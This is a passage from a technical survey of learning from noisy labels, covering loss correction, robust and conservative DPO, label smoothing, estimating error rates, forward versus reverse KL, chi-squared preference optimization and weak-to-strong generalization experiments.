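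| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, clean labels | 97.9 | 90.1 | 68.5 | 86.7 |
| Cross-entropy, noisy labels | 53.0 | 53.6 | 17.1 | 58.1 |
| Backward, true T | 93.0 | 74.3 | 36.8 | 82.1 |
| Forward, true T | 97.3 | 87.6 | 68.4 | 80.9 |
| Backward, estimated T | 67.4 | 66.7 | 18.5 | 77.0 |
| Forward, estimated T | 64.9 | 77.6 | 15.9 | 73.0 |

With the true matrix, forward correction removed nearly all the damage on the three image datasets, even though most deer were labelled "horse". A loss that only favours the most common label could not do this. Forward correction works here because the matrix specifies that real horses always keep their label, so a picture that would be labelled "horse" 60% of the time and "deer" 40% must show a deer.

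Backward correction did worse on images. Patrini and colleagues suspect either numerical trouble from inverting T or a change in the shape of the loss that makes training harder. For example, the corrected loss has no lower limit, so a network that memorises its labels can keep lowering the loss by making more confident predictions.

### Robust DPO and conservative DPO

For a comparison between two answers, the opposite label swaps the winner and the loser. Nishimori and colleagues prove that even if raters favour one position, the unequal error rates reduce to a single rate, because swapping the two answers also swaps the label. For example, if raters err on 30% of pairs when the second answer is better and on 10% when the first is, randomly ordering the answers gives an error rate of 20% for every pair.

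Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the 2013 correction to DPO. Let m be the margin in implicit reward and L(m) = −log σ(m) the ordinary DPO loss. Then

robust DPO loss = [(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, adds the opposite-label term instead of subtracting it:

conservative DPO loss = (1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m).

At a noise rate of 20%, robust DPO has the weights 1.33 and −0.33, and conservative DPO has 0.8 and 0.2. Because L(−m) − L(m) = m, both losses simplify:

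- Robust DPO is L(m) − 0.33m, or in general L(m) − εm/(1 − 2ε). It is ordinary DPO plus a multiple of the unhinged loss.
- Conservative DPO is L(m) + 0.2m, or in general L(m) + εm.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up at ε = 0.2. The last column is for DPO with forward correction, which uses the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)].

| Margin | DPO | Robust DPO | Conservative DPO | Forward-corrected DPO |
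|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.32 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.35 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

At an error rate of 20%, conservative DPO raises the margin only to log 4, about 1.39, where the model gives the label a probability of 80%. It pushes larger margins back down. Robust DPO always pushes the margin up with a strength of at least 0.33, so it can raise the margin without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that robust DPO also pushes harder than ordinary DPO in the wrong direction on flipped pairs. They rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, so that the extra pushes in the wrong direction cancel on average.

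This cancellation happens only when similar pairs have different labels, or when the model is too limited to treat each pair separately. A preference dataset usually contains each pair only once, and a large network can fit each label individually. Robust DPO then rewards ever more confidence in all the labels, including the wrong ones. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their theory by limiting the size of the model's parameters. Under conservative DPO, a network that fits every label individually still learns the wrong preferences, but only up to a margin of 1.39.

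Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) prove in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* that neither robust DPO nor conservative DPO is redescending. At 20% noise, as the model becomes certain that a label is wrong, the label's weight approaches 1.33 under robust DPO, 0.8 under conservative DPO and zero under forward correction. Chowdhury and colleagues mention the forward-corrected loss but set it aside because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. However, a theorem by Patrini and colleagues shows that a flexible model has the same best solution under both. Robust DPO did better than conservative DPO in Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, but Fujisawa and colleagues later found it no better than ordinary DPO on one dataset with 40% noise.

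### Label smoothing

Conservative DPO is a form of label smoothing, a common technique that takes some of the weight off the given label and spreads it evenly over all classes, including the given one. With K classes and a smoothing rate r, the given label gets the weight 1 − r + r/K and each other label gets r/K. Conservative DPO has two classes, so ε = 0.2 corresponds to a smoothing rate of 0.4.

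Smoothing looks like the wrong response to random errors. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, point out that smoothing is equivalent to adding uniform noise to the labels. Suppose everybody prefers answer A and raters flip 20% of the labels. Ordinary DPO then learns a probability of 0.8. Conservative DPO learns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, as if the labels had been randomly flipped a second time at the same rate. Robust DPO would learn the true probability, 1.

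Lukasik and colleagues nevertheless found that smoothing was competitive with loss correction on noisy labels. They also found that when a smaller model learned from a larger one trained on noisy data, smoothing the larger model's training labels helped. The calculation with 0.68 assumes unlimited data, whereas smoothing helps with a finite dataset by making the network less likely to fit any single label with full confidence.

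Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, place smoothing and correction on one scale by allowing r to be negative. For two classes with equal error rates, the 2013 correction is label smoothing at a rate of −2ε/(1 − 2ε), or −0.67 at 20% noise. If r* is the best smoothing rate for clean labels, the best rate for noisy ones is

r = (r* − 2ε) / (1 − 2ε).

If a smoothing rate of 0.4 is best for clean labels, the best rate at 20% noise is zero, because flipping 20% of the labels already smooths them by 0.4. With more noise, the best rate is negative.

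Their experiments partly support this. The table gives test accuracy (%) under uniform noise for the best positive and best negative rates they tried.

| Dataset and noise | No smoothing | Positive rate | Negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 85.1 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 80.4 | 82.1 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 75.3 | 74.2 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 48.0 | 54.3 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 38.1 | 41.6 | 46.5 |

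Negative smoothing became the better choice as noise increased, as the theory predicts. But the best rate on CIFAR-10 was −6 at all three noise levels. If no smoothing is best for clean labels, the theory for ten classes gives a best rate of −0.29 at 20% noise and −2 at 60%. The gains therefore cannot come only from cancelling the noise. Training with a negative rate from the start also tended to get stuck in poor solutions. For each rate, Wei and colleagues therefore reported the better of two results, one from using the rate from the start and one from using it after normal training.

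In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, forward correction reached 53.0% accuracy, negative smoothing 58.5% and early-learning regularization 68.0%. Liu and colleagues designed early-learning regularization to stop networks from memorising wrong labels.

Corrections also modestly improved reward models. Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three preference datasets and trained small networks to predict ratings. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.09 with the ordinary loss, 0.12 with forward correction and 0.20 with negative smoothing. Their own method, which leaves out answers whose ratings conflict with those of similar answers, reached 0.31. On the other two datasets, forward correction raised R² by 0.01 and 0.03.

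### The price in data

The correction removes the average effect of the flips but makes the loss more variable. In the example with 30% noise, ordinary cross-entropy is 0.22 when the label is right and 1.61 when it is wrong, a difference of 1.39. The corrected values are −0.82 and 2.65, a difference of 3.47. In general, the correction multiplies the difference by 1/(1 − 2ε).

A developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples to average out the wider spread. The same factor applies to symmetric losses, so the increase comes from the noise rather than this correction. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound of this form for robust DPO. The bound holds when training changes only the last layer of the language model and the reference model's answers are varied enough to cover everything that matters for the reward.

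| Noise rate | Data needed, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

By this measure, 100,000 comparisons with 40% noise are worth 4,000 clean ones.

With little data, a smaller correction can work better because it adds less variance, though it leaves some bias. *High-dimensional Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) therefore treats the rates in the formula as settings to optimise, which need not equal the true error rates.

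### Estimating the error rate

*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know the error rates as the bottleneck of these methods. In experiments by Patrini and colleagues, the accuracy of forward correction on CIFAR-100 fell from 68.4% with the true matrix to 15.9% with an estimated one, slightly below the accuracy of uncorrected training.

They estimated the error rates from the noisy labels alone. They first trained a network on those labels without correction, then looked for an example of each class that the network classified with very high confidence. If that example certainly belongs to the class, any probability the network gives to other labels must come from labelling errors. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) uses the same idea for two classes and takes the smallest predicted probability of a label as the error rate. With 30% random flips,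 an accurate network's predictions range from 0.3 to 0.7, so the estimate is 0.3.

Estimating the error rate from a network's predicted probabilities can fail in two ways. A network that has memorised its labels predicts probabilities close to 0 and 1, so the estimated error rate is far too low. The method also requires examples with no real doubt about the answer. If even the clearest comparison in a dataset divides people 90 to 10, the estimate is 10% even though nobody has made a mistake.

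Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the error rate in preference data with Hölder-DPO, a redescending loss. They measure how much of the dataset the trained model accounts for and count the rest as noise. On film reviews with artificially flipped labels, the estimates were accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off. At a true rate of 40%, the default setting gave 24%, and other settings gave between 25% and 44%. The method assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability, but this is unlikely to be true when people are nearly evenly divided.

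Estimates of the noise rate in HH-RLHF include about 25%, the 15% that Gemini found in the training pairs, and the 39% from Cleanlab. The choice of estimate matters for robust DPO because it sets the multiple of the margin that the loss subtracts. That multiple would be 0.21 at a rate of 15%, 0.50 at 25% and 1.77 at 39%.

Clean labels give a more reliable estimate of the error rate. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) criticises Patrini and colleagues' method for its strong assumptions and uses trusted labels instead. A modest number of trusted labels is enough to estimate a single error rate. If an expert checks 400 randomly chosen comparisons and finds 20% wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 24%. But trusted labels can be more useful as training data. On Clothing1M, Patrini and colleagues computed T from 50,000 images that had both clean and noisy labels.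 Forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.8%, and further training on the 50,000 clean labels raised it to 80.4%.

Chowdhury and colleagues instead suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. Fujisawa and colleagues object that this requires clean validation data. With uniform noise, however, noisy comparisons can also be used for validation, just as noisy held-out labels can be used for early stopping.

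*Peer Loss Functions* proposes a loss that doesn't require an estimate of the error rate. It takes the ordinary loss on each example and subtracts the model's loss on a random example paired with the label of another random example. A model gains nothing by matching labels just because they are common, since it would match the random labels equally well. In a comparison by Wei and colleagues on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, this loss reached 62.2% accuracy, well above forward correction.

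### What happens if the rate is wrong?

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A, and raters flip 20% of the labels, so A wins 74% of the recorded comparisons. If a developer sets the error rate in robust DPO to e, the best prediction with unlimited data is (0.74 − e)/(1 − 2e).

| Rate used | Probability learned | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0.90 | 2.20 |
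| 0.25 | 0.98 | 3.89 |
| 0.30 | No solution | Grows without limit |

If the assumed error rate is too low, the loss corrects only part of the noise, which is still better than no correction. If it is too high, the model becomes overconfident, and above 26% in this example the loss has no minimum. A low estimate is therefore safer when the true rate is uncertain. At any assumed rate below one half, the preferred answer stays the same for a flexible model, and only the size of the reward difference is wrong.

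An average error rate is inaccurate when some questions are harder to judge than others. If raters flip 5% of the labels on cooking questions and 35% on medical questions, a single rate of 20% is too high for cooking and too low for medicine.

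## Does the direction of the divergence decide which mistakes are copied?

Loss correction depends on an error rate that developers rarely know. If the supervisor is a model that gives probabilities instead of single labels, developers can also change how the loss measures the difference between the supervisor's probabilities and the trained model's. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, argue that the usual measure, forward KL, risks making a strong model overfit a weak supervisor's unreliable judgements. They recommend reverse KL, which they expect to pass on mainly the supervisor's confident judgements.

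### Two directions

Let qᵢ be the supervisor's probability for answer i, and pᵢ the model's. The two divergences are

forward KL = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

reverse KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Forward KL is an average over the supervisor's distribution, so it becomes very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that the supervisor considers possible. Reverse KL is an average over the model's distribution. It rises little when the model gives no probability to an answer that the supervisor considers unlikely, but becomes very large when the model gives high probability to an answer that the supervisor nearly rules out.

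Ordinary cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the entropy of the supervisor's prediction, where entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The supervisor's entropy stays fixed during training, so minimising cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising forward KL. Reverse cross-entropy equals reverse KL plus the entropy of the model's prediction. This entropy changes as the model learns, so minimising reverse cross-entropy and minimising reverse KL can produce different models.

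### Fitting one curve to two peaks

In the usual example, the supervisor's distribution has two peaks and the model can produce only one. Suppose the supervisor's prediction of some number is a mixture of two bell curves, or Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 1. One is centred at −3 and has 60% of the probability, and the other is centred at +3 and has 40%. The model can choose only the centre and width of a single Gaussian.

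Forward KL is lowest when the curve has the same mean and variance as the supervisor's distribution, with a centre of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 3.1. The curve covers both peaks, but its most likely value lies in the valley between them, where the supervisor's density is 6% of its maximum. Reverse KL is lowest when the curve sits almost exactly on the larger peak and leaves out the smaller one. If training starts near the smaller peak, it can get stuck there.

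Researchers call the first behaviour mass-covering and the second mode-seeking. Yao and colleagues base their argument on a similar distinction. Mass-covering is useful in distillation, where a large model teaches a smaller one, because a good teacher's less likely answers carry information. If the teacher gives "tiger" a higher probability than "dog" for an image of a cat, the student learns that cats look more like tigers than dogs. A weak supervisor's less likely answers may be mostly noise, in which case a model loses little by ignoring them.

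But mode-seeking selects the larger peak, whether or not it is correct. Reverse KL therefore removes a mistake at +3, the smaller peak. If the mistake is at −3, reverse KL keeps it and removes the correct answer, which forward KL would have kept.

### A family of divergences

Both directions of KL are f-divergences. For each answer i, let u = pᵢ/qᵢ, the model's probability divided by the supervisor's. An f-divergence is the sum of qᵢ f(u) over all answers, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The last two columns of the table show f when the model gives an answer zero probability (u = 0) and when it gives the answer ten times the supervisor's probability (u = 10).

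| Divergence | f(u) | u = 0 | u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u − 1 − log u | Infinite | 6.7 |
| Reverse KL | u log u − u + 1 | 1 | 14.0 |
| Jeffreys (forward plus reverse KL) | (u − 1) log u | Infinite | 20.7 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½[u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2)] | 0.35 | 2.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | (1 − √u)² | 1 | 4.7 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 1 | 81 |
| Total variation | ½\|u − 1\| | 0.5 | 4.5 |

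Many papers omit the terms in u − 1 from the two KL formulas, which makes no difference because they add up to zero over all answers. The scales differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For example, chi-squared tolerates a dropped answer but strongly penalises an inflated one.

### A supervisor that is 55% sure

Suppose a supervisor gives probability 0.55 to the right answer, 0.40 to a plausible wrong one and 0.05 to an absurd one. A model that can output any probabilities will match all three numbers under forward KL, reverse KL or any other divergence in the table, because each divergence is zero only when the match is exact. If users sample from this model, 45% of the answers will be wrong.

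*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this limit. Under any f-divergence, the strong model's error differs from its supervisor's by at most an amount proportional to the square root of their disagreement. A strong model that fits the supervisor's labels perfectly therefore does no better than the supervisor.

Work on distilling language models also casts doubt on the simple picture of two peaks. In *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) found neither mode-seeking nor its opposite. They report that both directions converge to the same result after enough training, but that developers seldom train language models for that long. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that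 this equivalence requires a sufficiently large student and exact optimisation, which are rare in practice. The direction can therefore matter, but only because the student is too small or the training is incomplete.

### When the model is limited

Suppose a model must divide its probability equally among whichever of the three answers it keeps. Under forward KL, it has to keep all three, since dropping any answer makes the loss infinite. Under reverse KL, the loss is 0.60 if it keeps only the right answer, 0.06 if it also keeps the plausible wrong one, and 0.40 if it keeps all three. Minimizing reverse KL therefore removes the absurd answer, which is the supervisor's least likely error, but raises the probability of the plausible mistake, the more serious error, to match that of the right answer.

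A more realistic limit is that a model cannot tell some questions apart and has to give them all the same prediction. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for the best shared prediction. Under forward KL, it is the ordinary average of the supervisor's probabilities. Under reverse KL with two possible answers, its log-odds are the average of the supervisor's log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), which gives confident predictions much more influence. The table shows the result for three such questions.

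| Supervisor's probabilities for the right answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 0.01, 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

In both rows, one confident judgement outweighs two hesitant ones that disagree with it. The confident judgement is correct in the first row and wrong in the second. Reverse KL helps here if the supervisor is usually right when confident, and does harm if its confident judgements are often wrong. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reverse KL may amplify extreme noise and the weak model's biases.

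Reverse KL mostly did better in the experiments, but the tasks had only two possible answers. Such tasks have no third, absurd answer to drop, so the argument about noise in the less likely classes cannot fully explain the gains. A difference in training speed could explain some of them.

### When training stops early

Under forward KL, gradient descent pushes an answer's score by qᵢ − pᵢ, as under cross-entropy. Under reverse KL, the push is pᵢ(D − log(pᵢ/qᵢ)), where D is the whole divergence. The table shows the pushes, in order, for the right, plausible and absurd answers when the supervisor gives them probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05.

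| Model's current probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | +0.22, +0.07, −0.28 | +0.30, +0.20, −0.50 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | −0.35, +0.31, +0.04 | −0.18, +0.16, +0.02 |
| 0.99, 0.009, 0.001 | −0.44, +0.39, +0.05 | −0.04, +0.04, +0.00 |

When a model starts by giving every answer the same probability, reverse KL is no better than forward KL at separating the right answer from the plausible mistake. Reverse KL quickly lowers the probability of the absurd answer, but it also raises the probability of the mistake three times as strongly as forward KL does. This fits the finding by Jung, Yoon and colleagues in *ToDi* that forward KL mainly raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the student model underestimates, while reverse KL mainly lowers the probability of those it overestimates.

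When a strong model already gives the right answer a high probability, forward KL pulls it harder towards the supervisor's mistake the further apart their predictions are. Under reverse KL, the pull contains the factor pᵢ, so it fades as the model's probability for the mistake approaches zero, much as it does under MAE. At 99% confidence in the right answer, the pull is a tenth as strong as under forward KL, so a short training run does little damage.

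The same mechanism also preserves the strong model's own errors. If the strong model is 99% sure of a wrong answer and the supervisor is right, reverse KL corrects the error slowly. Reverse KL with short training therefore relies on the strong model already being more accurate than the supervisor's labels.

### Reverse cross-entropy and certainty

Reverse cross-entropy is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. The supervisor's probabilities are fixed, so for the three answers the loss is

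0.60 × p(right) + 0.92 × p(plausible) + 3.00 × p(absurd).

This loss is linear in the model's probabilities, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the answer with the smallest coefficient. The model becomes certain of the right answer, with a loss of 0.60, whereas copying the supervisor would give a loss of 0.85. If the supervisor had given 0.40 to the right answer and 0.55 to the plausible wrong one, the model would have become certain of the wrong one.

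| Loss | Probability of the right answer if the supervisor gives it 0.55 | Probability if the supervisor gives it 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Reverse KL | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Reverse cross-entropy | 1 | 0 |

All three losses leave the same answer ranked first, so an unrestricted model makes the same mistakes under each of them if users always take its top answer. The losses differ when a chatbot samples its answers. Suppose the supervisor's top answer is right on 70% of such questions and the plausible alternative is right on the other 30%. A model that copies the supervisor's probabilities answers wrongly 49.5% of the time, while one trained with reverse cross-entropy answers wrongly 30% of the time. Reverse cross-entropy gives fewer wrong answers as long as the top answer is right more than 47% of the time. With reverse cross-entropy, though, the model's probabilities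 no longer indicate any uncertainty on the questions it gets wrong.

With two classes, the best solution also does not depend on the supervisor's general level of confidence. Xu and colleagues prove that shrinking every label towards one half leaves the minimiser of reverse cross-entropy unchanged. A supervisor that is 51% sure of each answer therefore leads to the same solution as one that is 99% sure of the same answers. But if a supervisor's confidence varies between questions that the model cannot distinguish, confident judgements still count for more. In the second row of the table with three such questions, reverse cross-entropy would make the model certain of the wrong answer.

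Reverse cross-entropy also connects the KL divergences to the symmetric losses. When each example has a single label and a constant such as −4 replaces the logarithm of zero, reverse cross-entropy becomes a multiple of MAE. Wang and colleagues added this term to cross-entropy, and *NLKI* (2025) uses the same combination to train models that answer questions about images.

Reverse KL with the same replacement is not symmetric, because it subtracts the entropy of the model's prediction from reverse cross-entropy. In the earlier example, where 30% of the labels on correct answers are flipped, the best prediction is 0.70 under forward KL, 0.83 under reverse KL and 1 under reverse cross-entropy. Reverse cross-entropy tolerates random flips because it is linear in the model's prediction, and reverse KL tolerates them only partly.

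### Distance to the reference model

Preference training uses a divergence for another purpose, which is to keep an RLHF model close to its reference model. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two, averaged over the trained model's distribution. People also call this penalty reverse KL, but it does not measure the distance to anyone's labels. The human labels enter through the reward. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour, whether the labels are right or wrong.

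DPO contains the same penalty implicitly, and Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, showed how to replace it with other f-divergences. Let u now be π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the factor by which training has changed an answer's probability. At the best solution, the reward of an answer equals β f′(u) plus a constant, where f′ is the slope of f. The constant is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels, which gives

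loss = −log σ(β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l)),

with u_w for the answer labelled better and u_l for the other. For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u plus a constant, and the formula is ordinary DPO. For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u plus a constant.

The derivation requires that f′ be undefined at u = 0, so that the best model never gives an answer zero probability. Otherwise, answers with zero probability add an extra term that does not cancel. Both KL directions and the Jensen–Shannon divergence meet this condition, but total variation and chi-squared do not.

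The choice of f changes how far the model must move to express a given preference. Suppose β = 0.1 and the model must reach a margin of 1 while the better answer's probability stays the same. The other answer's probability then has to fall by a factor of about 22,000 under reverse KL, but only by a factor of 11 under forward KL.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small language model, on HH-RLHF with several divergences. They measured how accurately it predicted people's choices and how much its 25 answers to each test prompt varied. Self-BLEU measures the overlap between answers, so a lower value means more variety. The α-divergences lie between the two KL directions.

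| Divergence from the reference model | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Forward KL gave the most varied answers, but its accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Jensen–Shannon made answers slightly more varied and slightly reduced accuracy. The experiment does not test tolerance of wrong labels, because the researchers did not add errors to the training and test data or correct the existing ones.

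The formula gives little reason to expect such tolerance. The outer part of the loss is still −log σ(margin), so the gradient weight approaches 1 as the model assigns a label less probability. With forward KL, the pull on the answer labelled better also grows as the model makes that answer less likely, in proportion to 1/u. The choice of f also does not change the reward difference that best fits the labels. In the earlier example, where random flips reduced a 90% preference to 66%, that difference is 0.66 for every f. Losses based on density-power or Hölder divergences, such as Hölder-DPO, change the outer part instead.

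### Chi-squared preference optimization

A reward learned from a limited dataset can be wrong even if every label is right, because the dataset may contain few examples of some kinds of answer. The model may then shift towards answers whose reward is overestimated, which researchers call over-optimisation. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this. If rewards range from 0 to R, training with this penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(R/β).

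χPO adds a chi-squared penalty, which grows much faster than the KL penalty as the model raises an answer's probability. This limits the increase to a factor of roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11, compared with 22,000 under KL alone. χPO replaces log u in the DPO loss with u + log u and caps the resulting margin. The logarithm comes from keeping some KL penalty, which meets the condition that chi-squared alone fails.

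In an example that Huang and colleagues construct, there are four possible answers to a prompt. With one choice of its parameters, the reference model gives 50% to a safe answer with a reward of 0.5, 5% each to two rare answers, and 40% to an answer with no value. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but neither appears in the dataset, so the labels do not show which is which. Suppose the fitted reward gets them the wrong way round, and β is 0.1:

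| Model | Probability of the worthless rare answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 26% | 0.36 |

A larger β would also restrain DPO in this case. But Huang and colleagues prove that on some problems no value of β works well, because DPO either over-optimises or stays too close to the reference model. They also prove that the amount of data χPO needs to match a good model depends on how well the dataset covers that model's answers, not every possible answer.

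The raters in the example made no mistakes, and the guarantee assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, so χPO addresses over-optimisation rather than wrong labels. It can still limit the damage from a wrong label, because it restricts how far any error in the reward can promote a rare answer. But if raters consistently overrate an answer that the reference model already gives 40% of the time, a limit of 11 times that probability has no effect, because it is above 100%.

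To deal with corrupted labels, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SquareχPO*, kept the chi-squared penalty but replaced the logarithmic loss with a squared loss on the predicted probability. They proved a guarantee that holds when some labels are corrupted. Under the squared loss, a label that the model gives a very low probability has little influence. At a margin of −4, the gradient weight is 0.03, compared with 0.98 under the logarithmic loss.

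### Loss of diversity

Much recent work on the direction of KL concerns models that solve problems with checkable answers. Training often makes such a model rely on a single way of solving a problem. Its first attempt becomes more likely to succeed, but pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, can fall.

Several papers blame reverse KL for mode collapse. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a model trained with a reverse KL penalty used one style of solution, while one trained with forward KL kept several. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reverse KL when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that forward KL requires samples from the target distribution, which are hard to obtain, so it approximates forward KL within groups of attempts.

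However, *The Choice of Divergence* also found that pass@k fell without a KL penalty. This suggests that pursuing reward narrows the model and that reverse KL fails to prevent it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the goal of maximising expected reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that a KL penalty preserved some of the diversity of a capable starting model but lowered training accuracy.

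GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" are misleading here. The reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the distribution that training aims for. With a weak penalty, that distribution is usually concentrated whichever direction of KL is used. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under forward KL, the total probability of all strategies except the best is at most β/Δ times their share in the reference model, where Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best strategy and any other.

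For example, suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0.9, and β is 0.01. Training with forward KL reduces the second strategy's probability from 50% to 4.8%, and training with reverse KL reduces it to less than 0.005%.

If two correct solutions have the same reward and the reference model makes one ten times as likely as the other, the target keeps that ratio under both directions of the divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to all high-reward solutions, and report that this works with either direction.

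A concentrated target also magnifies mistakes in the reward. If the second strategy in the two-strategy example is actually better, and mistaken labels produced the 0.1 difference in reward, training nearly eliminates the better strategy under reverse KL but leaves it with 4.8% of the probability under forward KL.

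## Do these losses stop a strong model from copying a weaker supervisor?

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, so the mistakes in its training data are the weaker model's typical errors, not randomly flipped labels. Burns and colleagues designed the standard experiment in 2023 to simulate a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. Most later tests of reverse KL and related losses use the same design.

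### The original experiment

For each task, Burns and colleagues took four steps:

1. They split the data in half and trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on the correct labels of the first half.
2. The supervisor labelled the second half. Except in chess, its labels were probabilities.
3. They trained a larger model, the student, on these weak labels with cross-entropy.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done.

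The performance gap recovered is the student's gain over its supervisor, divided by the gain of the copy trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and the human comparisons OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

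| Task | Share of the gap recovered with cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The strong models outperformed their weaker supervisors in nearly every setting, but the gain was smallest in reward modelling, the step of RLHF that depends most directly on human judgement.

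### Signs of copying

In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on correct labels often rose and then fell well before the end of training. The student saw each comparison only once, so it could not have been memorising individual labels and must have been learning its supervisor's errors as a pattern.

Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap in reward modelling. On the language datasets, it would have recovered 15 points more than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when accuracy on held-out weak labels peaked. But finding the best moment requires correct labels, because the held-out weak labels contain the same errors as the training labels.

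Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. Students trained with cross-entropy often agreed noticeably more than that, so they must have shared some of the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, although they had more capacity to fit the labels.

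### The auxiliary confidence loss

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. Let f be the student's probability that an answer is correct and w the supervisor's. The auxiliary confidence loss is

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy with label w + α × cross-entropy with label h,

where h is 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves so that half the examples in each batch lie above it, which prevents the student from satisfying the extra term by giving the same answer to everything. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

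The two terms sum to ordinary cross-entropy with the mixed label (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose an answer is correct, but the supervisor gives it only a 0.3 probability of being correct, while the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary cross-entropy pulls the student's score down with a strength of 0.6. With α = 0.75, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 0.825, and the pull shrinks to 0.075. If the student's probability were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the loss would push it up towards 0.825, away from the supervisor's label.

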